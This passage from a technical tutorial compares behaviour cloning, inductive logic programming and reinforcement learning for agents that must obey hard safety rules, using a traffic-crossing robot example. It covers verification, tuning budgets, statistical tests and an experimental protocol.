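| DAgger | 57% | 4% | 62% | 0% |
| IUPE | 75% | 5% | 80% | 0% |

The other three methods also failed completely when both the start and the goal moved. Every demonstration had led from the lower left to the upper right, so "go up and right where possible" accounted for much of the data without reference to a goal. The failure may therefore be due to the demonstrations as much as to the methods. DAgger could not correct this because it ran only in the training mazes.

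Cloning's low success rate in new mazes was partly due to the small network and short training. After ten times as much training, the same clone solved all the training mazes and 34% of the new ones. A clone with a larger network, ResNet-18, solved 53% of the new ones. Gavenski and Rodrigues still doubt that it learned to navigate, since it failed in almost half of the new mazes. A researcher who tested only the small network would have greatly underestimated cloning.

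Labyrinth also has a variant with a safety rule that forbids the agent from stepping on ice. Each maze has at least two routes to the goal, and the ice covers cells that belong to only one of them. At test time, researchers can move the ice to the other route and leave the walls, start and goal unchanged. An agent that learned to avoid certain cells rather than ice will walk onto the ice, just as the clone drives through the light at row 25.

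### Obeying when it gets in the way

An agent may also obey a rule because it is unable to break it. Potham (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles*, found this with language models that moved through a 4 × 4 grid towards a goal. The models had no special training for the task, and their instructions included one of three rules: never step on red floor, never pick up a blue key, or always pick up a yellow ball before opening a door.

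Each rule had four layouts. In two of them the agent could reach the goal only by breaking the rule, and in the other two it could reach the goal without breaking it. Six models played every layout ten times with the rule and ten times without it, for a total of 1,440 episodes.

Average obedience ranged from 67% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 100% for o4-mini. On the red floor alone, it ranged from 0% to 100%. Llama 4 Scout obeyed the blue-key rule in 95% of episodes and Llama 4 Maverick in only 30%, but Scout was the weaker agent and often failed to pick anything up. Every model obeyed the ball rule perfectly. Potham suggests this is because the rule requires an action instead of forbidding one, but agents that never managed to open a door would also have a perfect record.

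Including the rule in the instructions also lowered success in layouts where the agents could obey it and still reach the goal. In one with a simple detour, success fell from 80% to 14%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking obeyed in 97% of episodes overall, but its success in such layouts fell from over 80% to 20%.

These percentages are a poor guide to current systems because they come from early 2025 models and only ten trials per layout, but the test design is more useful. We should test the crossing robot at red lights where waiting makes it miss a deadline, and check that it still crosses on green. We also need to place it in front of a light, because a robot that never reaches the road has a violation rate of zero whether or not it has learned the rule.

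### Proving the rule for every state

A test covers only the situations that somebody chose or sampled. For a logic program, we can sometimes prove that no violation exists. The standard method is resolution, which assumes that the program breaks the rule and derives a contradiction. For the correct waiting rule, we start from five statements, where s0 is a supposed state in which the robot enters crossing c0 on red:

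```
1. not enters(S, C) or not red(C, S) or wait(S)   learned rule
2. not wait(S) or not forward(S)                one action per step
3. enters(s0, c0)                               supposed violation
4. red(c0, s0)                                  supposed violation
5. forward(s0)                                  supposed violation
```

Resolution combines two statements if one contains a fact and the other its negation, and cancels that pair. Combining statement 1 with statements 3 and 4 leaves `wait(s0)`. Combining `wait(s0)` with statement 2 leaves `not forward(s0)`, which contradicts statement 5. The violation is therefore impossible on every map, with any number of crossings.

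The same proof fails for the rules that mention rows 17 and 36, because we haven't assumed that s0 is in one of those rows. It succeeds if we add the fact that robots enter crossings only from those two rows. To complete the proof, we therefore have to write down the assumption on which the clone depends, and anyone who moves a crossing can see that the assumption no longer holds.

Rules like these refer to objects but contain no functions that create new ones, so there are only finitely many facts to derive and the search always ends. It can still take very long for large programs. Rules with "not" in their conditions need more careful treatment than the rules in this example.

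Proofs about neural networks are harder. A typical network consists of units that output $\max(0,x)$, where $x$ is a weighted sum of their inputs. A verifier calculates limits on each unit's output, layer by layer, for a whole range of inputs. Suppose two units both output $\max(0,x)$ and the network subtracts one from the other, so the result is always zero. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, each unit's output does too, and a verifier that treats them separately calculates limits of −1 and 1 for the result. These limits are too loose to prove that the result never exceeds 0.5. Splitting the range of $x$ in half tightens the limits to −0.5 and 0.5 in each half, which completes the proof.

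With many inputs and units, the number of pieces can grow exponentially, so the verifier may run out of time, as it did on some of Corsi and colleagues' small robot networks.

Newer verifiers such as α,β-CROWN use graphics processors and can handle some image networks with millions of weights. They usually prove that small changes to one given image leave the network's answer unchanged. They cannot prove that a robot stops at every red light, because nobody can define mathematically the set of all images that show a red light.

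Logic programs have this difficulty too. The proof above takes `red(c0, s0)` as given, so it doesn't cover a camera system that mistakes red for green. We have to measure those errors separately. If the camera system correctly reads all 300 randomly chosen test images of red lights, we can be 95% confident that it misreads fewer than about 1% of such images. This evidence is far weaker than a proof, and it doesn't cover foggy conditions if none of the images show fog.

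### Is ILP a safer way to learn?

When the inputs are already symbols, ILP has safety advantages besides readable rules and proofs. People can state a requirement directly in the background knowledge and change the program without retraining it. To make the robot stop at flashing red lights, somebody could add one rule and repeat the proof, whereas retraining a network might alter its behaviour elsewhere. Renaming predicates or repeating examples usually doesn't change what an ILP system learns, although wrong labels do.

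These advantages depend on people being able to express the requirement in logic, which is easy for "never enter on red" but not for "don't frighten pedestrians". If designers heavily restrict the possible rules to make learning work, they come close to writing the solution themselves.

Other methods also work better than ILP on most tasks. Neural networks have overtaken it even in areas of chemistry where it once did well. Far fewer researchers work on ILP, so it may be capable of more than its current results show, but it would still need symbolic data. Adding a neural network to read images removes that limit but also much of the safety case, because people can no longer read or verify the whole system.

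Inductive logic programming (ILP) may be more promising for learning the specification than for learning the policy. People label examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, an ILP system proposes a rule, and they correct the rule until it matches what they mean. A neural network can then serve as the policy, and the rule can be used both to block its unsafe actions and to test it.

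## How to set up a fair comparison

A comparison of cloning with learning by reward needs a precise question, because the design that answers one question may be useless for another. If a researcher wants to know which learner does better with the same information, all the learners need the same inputs, examples and help, even if nobody would build a real system that way. A company that wants robots on the street needs to know which method produces an acceptable robot for the least money. It can let each method use whatever suits it, as long as it counts all the costs, including the programmers' time.

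In Sharifi and Fallah's motorway experiment, Popper learned from hand-labelled states and the neural clone learned from recorded human driving. The experiment answers neither question, because the two learners had different information and the comparison did not count the work of labelling. Some newer papers are more careful about their claims. *EliteTable* (2026), which improves policies by editing their source code, notes that it offers no matched comparison with neural-network training and cannot yet attribute its gains to any one part of the system.

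### What each learner receives

The table lists what each kind of learner normally receives in a task like the crossing.

| Learner | Predicates | Oracle's demonstrations | Further oracle queries | Task reward | Rule | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural clone | optional | yes | no | no | no | no |
| ILP clone | required | yes | no | no | only if a predicate contains it | no |
| Interactive imitation | optional | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
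| Offline reinforcement learning | optional | yes | no | in the log | recorded costs, all zero | no |
| Model-free reinforcement learning | optional | no | no | yes | cost of each step | yes |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | optional | no | no | yes | cost of each step, or the rule as code | yes, or a model |
| Reinforcement learning with a shield | optional | no | no | yes | the rule as code | yes |
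| Constraint inference, then reward | depends on the method | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

If two learners differ in any column, that difference could explain their results. Researchers can remove some differences, for example by giving a network the truth values of an ILP system's predicates as inputs. Other differences are part of the methods, such as the reward that reinforcement learning requires. Researchers can only report those differences and their drawbacks.

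The "rule" column is the easiest to get wrong. An ILP system with a `legal_step` predicate already has the rule, however its training data is described. Pretrained models should also have their own entry, because a language model that writes policies uses what it learned in pretraining.

Learners may also differ in which policies they can express. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) requires every controller in its 14 games to use the same restricted programming language, so that it can compare an AI coding agent with an exhaustive search on equal terms. This works well for comparing two ways of finding a program, but it cannot show whether programs are better than networks, because the language cannot express a network's policy.

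### Networks with the inputs of a program

Several papers found that policies written as short programs perform better in unfamiliar situations than neural networks. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) repeated these comparisons and changed how the networks were trained.

In the racing simulator TORCS, the programs had completed laps on new tracks where the networks crashed. The networks had also driven faster on the training tracks, so Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that speed was the problem. The reward at each moment was

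$$\beta\,V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ its angle to the track and $d$ its distance from the centre line. Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 halved the reward for speed along the track. On the easier training track, the average lap then took the networks 77 seconds instead of 54, compared with 61 for the program. Of the 13 networks that learned to complete this track, ten could also drive one new track and nine could drive another. All four networks that learned a harder track could drive both of its test tracks.

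These figures exclude the 17 of 30 networks that never learned the easier training track and the 11 of 15 that never learned the harder one. If every run is counted, at most a third of the networks could drive any given new track, while the programs from all three search runs could. The experiment shows that a network can generalise here, but not that training reliably produces one that does.

The results were clearer in Karel, a grid world in which the programs sense only what is next to the agent. One of the earlier networks had seen the whole grid, but Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same narrow view as the programs, plus its own last action. The table shows average returns (1 is perfect) on grids of 100 × 100 cells, after training on grids no larger than 12 × 12.

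| Learner | Stairs | Maze | Top-off | Four corners | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Network, whole grid | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Network, narrow view and last action | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Another earlier network also had the narrow view but used a more complex architecture with a memory, and it did much worse, so the simple architecture probably helped too.

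The crossing robot could benefit in the same way. If its network receives only the values of `enters` and `red`, it cannot learn to wait in row 17, because its input contains no row numbers. But somebody has to know that row numbers are irrelevant, and that knowledge is part of the help the learner receives.

In a parking task, which method did better depended on the measure. Networks solved 18% of the test situations and programs 16%, but two of the 30 program runs solved all 100, and none of the 15 networks did. Rajabpour and colleagues read this as a sign that programs generalise better, though the difference between two runs in 30 and none in 15 could easily be chance (a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.5).

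They also built a maze task that they expected to favour programs. The program search, which used a language model to write code, found breadth-first search, which solves mazes of any size. The network mostly failed even on the training mazes. This comparison is less fair than their others. Breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells, as they acknowledge, and the network presumably had to walk. The language model's training data almost certainly included breadth-first search. The program search also ran only once, compared with 30 runs for the network.

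### Demonstrations, trials and working hours

Demonstrations and environment steps have no common unit, so a single axis labelled "data" is misleading. It is better to plot a separate curve of each learner's violation rate against the resource it uses. A single budget isn't enough, because the gap between methods can change with the budget. *DISEIL* (2026) compared ways of choosing which demonstrations to request from an expert, using the same policy, starting data, retraining schedule and test set throughout. Its method beat the strongest alternative by an average of 2.8 percentage points, and the lead was widest at the smallest budget and narrowed as the budget grew.

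From two such curves we can read an exchange rate. For a target violation rate $v$, it is

$$X(v) = \frac{\text{trial episodes the reward learner needs to reach } v}{\text{demonstrations the clone needs to reach } v}$$

The BabyAI ratios of 1.6 to 8.7 are exchange rates of this kind for a target success rate of 99%. The rate may differ at other targets, so researchers should report it for several. If one learner never reaches the target, there is no exchange rate, and researchers should report that failure instead.

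To compare what the two methods cost in money, we need prices as well as an exchange rate. Suppose a clone of the crossing oracle needs 500 demonstrations and a reinforcement learner needs 20,000 episodes to reach the same violation rate, so the exchange rate is 40. Suppose also that the oracle takes eight hours longer to write than the reward and cost functions. In a simulator that runs 100 episodes a second, the extra 19,500 episodes take just over three minutes, so writing an oracle to avoid them would waste time. On a real robot that needs a minute per episode, they take 325 hours.

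The results should include the hours people spent writing the oracle, the reward and the predicates, choosing the language bias, and labelling examples, even for versions that nobody used in the end. It helps to list the hours for the oracle separately, because a company that already has one doesn't need to spend them, but a reader starting from nothing does.

Interactive imitation needs a price for each answer from the expert. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, let a recorded pair of state and action cost 1 and an interactive label cost $C$. With a total budget of $K$, a clone gets $K/H$ episodes and an interactive learner gets $K/C$ labels. Up to constants, their losses are at most

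$$\text{cloning:}\quad \frac{RH\ln|\Pi|}{K}\qquad\qquad \text{interactive:}\quad \frac{C\mu H\ln|\Pi|}{K}$$

where $R$ is the range of the total reward, $H$ the horizon, $\Pi$ the set of candidate policies and $\mu$ the most that one wrong action can cost. The interactive learner has the better bound if $C < R/\mu$. For the crossing robot's task reward, where $R$ is 110 and $\mu$ is 2, a label could cost up to 55 times as much as a recorded pair. For the hard rule, where both are 1, interactive labels have no advantage in these bounds even at the same price.

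In simulated walking and running tasks, Li and Zhang's interactive method often matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. But it collected only one label per episode, and an episode could last 1,000 steps, so a run with 1,200 labels could need up to 1.2 million simulator steps. Li and Zhang don't count these steps, which is reasonable when a person provides the labels. When an oracle provides them, however, labeling takes almost no compute, and the simulator may account for most of the total.

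Two methods can train on the same number of simulated episodes and still use different amounts of computation. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) allowed both plain and interactive imitation 4,000 episodes. The interactive policies made lower-cost decisions, but for one of the experts they took more than twice as long to train.

For model-based learners, real and imagined steps need to be counted separately. An agent that takes 10,000 real steps and practises 100 imagined steps for each one takes a million imagined steps in all. If a graph shows only the real steps, the agent seems about 100 times as efficient as a model-free learner that took the same total number of steps. The real steps matter most when they are dangerous or slow, as they can be on a robot. Rule violations in real and imagined steps also need separate counts.

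### Controls

Each control tests a particular explanation for a learner's success or failure.

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the ILP system's predicates and examples | whether ILP leads because of how it learns or because of what it received |
| Clone of the safe episodes only | whether rewards help beyond sorting good episodes from bad |
| Interactive imitation | whether a clone fails because its data lacks the states it reaches |
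| Reward training with the oracle's rule as a cost | whether a reward learner breaks the rule only because nobody gave it one |
| The oracle | what score is possible, and whether the violation counter works |
| An agent that does nothing | whether a low violation rate requires any competence |
| A lookup of the closest recorded state | whether the test requires generalisation |
| A fixed policy with a shield | whether anyone needs a learner |

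Cloning only the safe episodes is a useful control when a person or a trained policy provides the data. The oracle should run twice, once with its own inputs and once with the learner's. The LEAD driving experiments suggest that a student can perform poorly because its teacher has information that the student lacks. If the oracle breaks the rule even with its own inputs, the oracle, the simulator or the program that counts violations has an error.

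The lookup baseline is easy to forget. Gavenski and Rodrigues tried it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that many imitation learning papers use as a benchmark. At each step, their program found the recorded state closest to the current one and copied the expert's action. It scored 3,530 points, while the expert scored 3,536. Matching the expert on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that a neural clone can do more than a table of recordings.

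### Tuning with equal effort

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, found that which method is better can depend on how many trained policies researchers can try before choosing one. The table shows the expected reward on Hopper of the best policy tried, if they pick which ones to try at random. CQL is the offline method from the drawer and maze experiments.

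| Policies tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | – | – | – |
| CQL | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 |

Cloning does better than CQL when three settings of each are tried. But cloning had only three settings and CQL had 30. An ordinary results table would list the best result for each method, 2,179 for cloning and 2,832 for CQL, so CQL would seem 30% better.

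Kurenkov and Kolesnikov then ran new tests in energy management, finance and industrial control, with the same number of settings for every method. Cloning was still competitive when they could try only a few policies. This matters most for tasks without a simulator. The crossing robot's researchers can try thousands of policies in simulation, so they have less reason to prefer a method that works on the first attempt.

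Researchers can calculate such a curve from a single round of tuning. If the $N$ trained policies have scores $V_1 \le \dots \le V_N$ and we try $b$ of them, chosen at random with repeats allowed, the expected best score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^b - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^b\right]$$

With scores of 25, 60 and 100, this gives 62 for one try and 78 for two.

When agents are judged on obeying rules, the best score alone is dangerous to rely on because it hides the violations committed while selecting the best setting. If half the settings produce a robot that runs red lights, testing four of them on a real street puts an average of two such robots there, however good the chosen one is. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov warn that their measure is of limited use in tasks where failures are serious. The results should therefore also include the violations committed during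 selection.

Uneven tuning may explain some contradictory findings. Kumar and colleagues point to two earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions about cloning and offline reinforcement learning on the same kind of demonstrations, and could not tell whether tuning was the reason. An equal search budget should include every choice that someone revises after seeing results. These choices include the reward weights and the penalty for a reward learner, and the list of predicates and the cap on rule length for an ILP system.

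The maps used for tuning must also differ from those in the final test. In the Labyrinth benchmark, one method, IUPE, solved 21% of the validation mazes but only 5% of the test mazes. If Gavenski and Rodrigues had reported only the validation result, its success rate would have looked about four times as high.

### What to measure

A fair comparison needs a measure of success as well as a violation rate, whether that rate is per episode or per rule-critical state. The table compares five robots on the original crossing map.

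| Robot | Episodes with a violation | Red lights it runs | Episodes that reach the goal | Success without violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always moves forward | 75% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Runs one red light in ten, at random | 9.75% | 10% | 100% | 90.25% |
| Waits forever at the first crossing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Never moves | 0% | undefined | 0% | 0% |

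The last column is the best single measure for a hard rule, because no robot can score well on it by ignoring the rule or by doing nothing. A low value doesn't show whether a robot ran red lights or got stuck, so the comparison still needs the other columns. Agreement with the oracle's actions is a poor substitute for any of these columns, as the robot with 98% agreement shows.

Rates per episode also depend on the route. A robot that runs one red light in a hundred has a per-episode violation rate of about 1% on the original map and about 39% on a route with 100 crossings. The rate per red light stays the same, so it is the better number to apply to another city.

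Violations during training should be counted separately, along with where they happened. A clone that learns from an oracle's recordings causes none during training, while a reinforcement learner without a shield may cause thousands. Those violations are no problem in a simulator, but they could rule out the method on a street.

Tests on new layouts should change one thing at a time. Lindner and colleagues tested their inferred constraints with new goals and, separately, in changed environments. Perturbation tests, such as moving a crossing or changing a light, can then help show what a policy depends on.

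When researchers add a new rule, such as one about flashing lights, they must decide what to give the learners, because no learner can obey a rule it has no way of knowing. They can give the imitators new demonstrations and the reward learners a new penalty, then measure how much data and work each kind of learner needs before it obeys.

### How many clean episodes are enough

Suppose a robot completes $n$ independent test episodes without a violation. A robot with a true violation rate of $p$ would do this with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

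$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 50 episodes without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, we need about 3,000 episodes without a violation, or about 4,750 episodes if we allow one violation.

Comparing two robots is a different calculation. In the motorway experiment, the rules had no collisions in 50 episodes and the network had six. If the two drivers were equally likely to crash, the probability that all six collisions would fall to the same driver is

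$$2 \times \binom{50}{6} \Big/ \binom{100}{6} \approx 0.027$$

This is a p-value of about 0.03, which is reasonable evidence that those particular rules were safer than that particular network. With five collisions instead of six, the p-value would be 0.056, so whether the result is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold depends on a single episode. Detecting small differences between good robots requires far more data. To have an 80% chance of telling a violation rate of 1% from one of 2%, we need about 2,300 episodes with each robot.

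Researchers often run between 10 and 60 trials on real robots, according to Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* Adding more trials when the result is unclear, then testing again, raises the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist. If two policies are equally good and researchers test for a difference at five evenly spaced points, using a 5% threshold each time, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%.

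Snyder and colleagues developed a test, STEP, that permits such checks. Users choose the acceptable rate of false alarms and the maximum number of trials in advance. After each pair of trials, they either conclude that one policy is better or continue testing. If the evidence is still weak at the maximum, they draw no conclusion. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier tests of this kind. It works with any yes-or-no outcome, including whether an episode contained a violation, but it assumes that the starting conditions are independent draws from the same distribution. In a fast simulator, running a fixed, large number of episodes is simpler.

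More test episodes cannot replace more training runs. Suppose we train five networks with different random seeds and test each in 1,000 episodes. Four never violate the rule, and the fifth violates it in 100 episodes. The pooled rate is 2%, and treating the 5,000 episodes as independent gives a margin of error of only 0.4 percentage points. But someone who trains a sixth network wants to know how likely it is to be a bad one. One bad network in five is consistent with a true share of bad networks from about 0.5% to 72%. We need 29 good runs in a row to show that fewer than 10% of training runs go wrong.

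ILP systems also need repeated runs, even if they use no random numbers, and the demonstrations have to change from run to run. Popper may return the same program whenever it is given the same examples, in which case 30 runs on those examples provide no more evidence than one.

### A protocol for the crossing robot

The steps below compare learners that have the same information. The numbers are suitable for a fast simulator.

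1. Write down the question before training anything: which learner most reliably produces a robot that reaches the goal and never enters on red, on roads it hasn't seen? Name two main comparisons, Popper against a network with the same inputs and examples, and that network against PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. Treat everything else as exploratory.

2. Generate the maps. Two crossings in 49 possible rows allow only 1,176 layouts, so give each map three or four. Use 1,000 layouts for training, 200 for validation and 3,000 for testing, with no layout in more than one set. Learners that practise in the simulator may do so only on the training maps.

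3. Let a fixed program supply the next step of the shortest path, so that each learner only decides whether to take it or wait. Every learner receives the robot's row, whether the next step enters a crossing, and the colour of the next light. The row number is there on purpose, because a learner should have the chance to make the mistake of memorising rows. A later version can let the learners choose among all four actions or work from camera images.

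4. Record the oracle on the training maps and give the imitators 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 episodes. Give the reward learners between 10,000 and 10 million steps, the task reward with a bonus for each row of progress, a cost of 1 for entering on red and a limit of zero. Count real and imagined steps separately, and log the time people spend on the oracle, reward and predicates.

5. Train the controls in the same way, including interactive imitation and the lookup of recorded states. Run the oracle, the robot that never moves and a robot that always takes the next step unless a shield stops it.

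6. Allow 20 settings for each learner at each budget, counting any change to the penalty, the reward or the language bias as a new setting. Choose the one with the highest rate of success without violation on the validation maps.

7. Train each chosen setting 30 times, with a new random seed and a new sample of demonstrations or trials each time.

8. Test every trained robot once on each of the 3,000 test maps. A robot passes if it never enters on red and reaches the goal in at least 99% of episodes. This is strict, since a robot with a true violation rate of 0.01% still fails about a quarter of the time. Then place each robot directly in front of 3,000 red lights, and in front of the same lights when they are green.

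9. Compare the number of robots that pass at the largest budget. With two main comparisons, each needs a p-value below 2.5% to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. If all 30 of one learner's robots pass and only 24 of the other's do, the p-value is 2.4%. Publish the result of every run, the curves for every budget and the exchange rates.

10. Add flashing red lights. Give the imitators 30 new demonstrations and the reward learners the new cost, and record what each needs in order to pass again. Check that the robots still stop at steady red lights.

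If the network passes as often as Popper, the choice of inputs explains more of the result than ILP does. If it passes less often and the failed networks wait in particular rows, Popper's preference for short rules probably explains the difference.

A company would add up the costs instead, and on this task it would not train anything, because a robot with a shield behaves exactly like the oracle and the shield requires only one if-statement. The comparison becomes useful to the company when the oracle is too slow for the robot or when the robot has to recognise the light through a camera.
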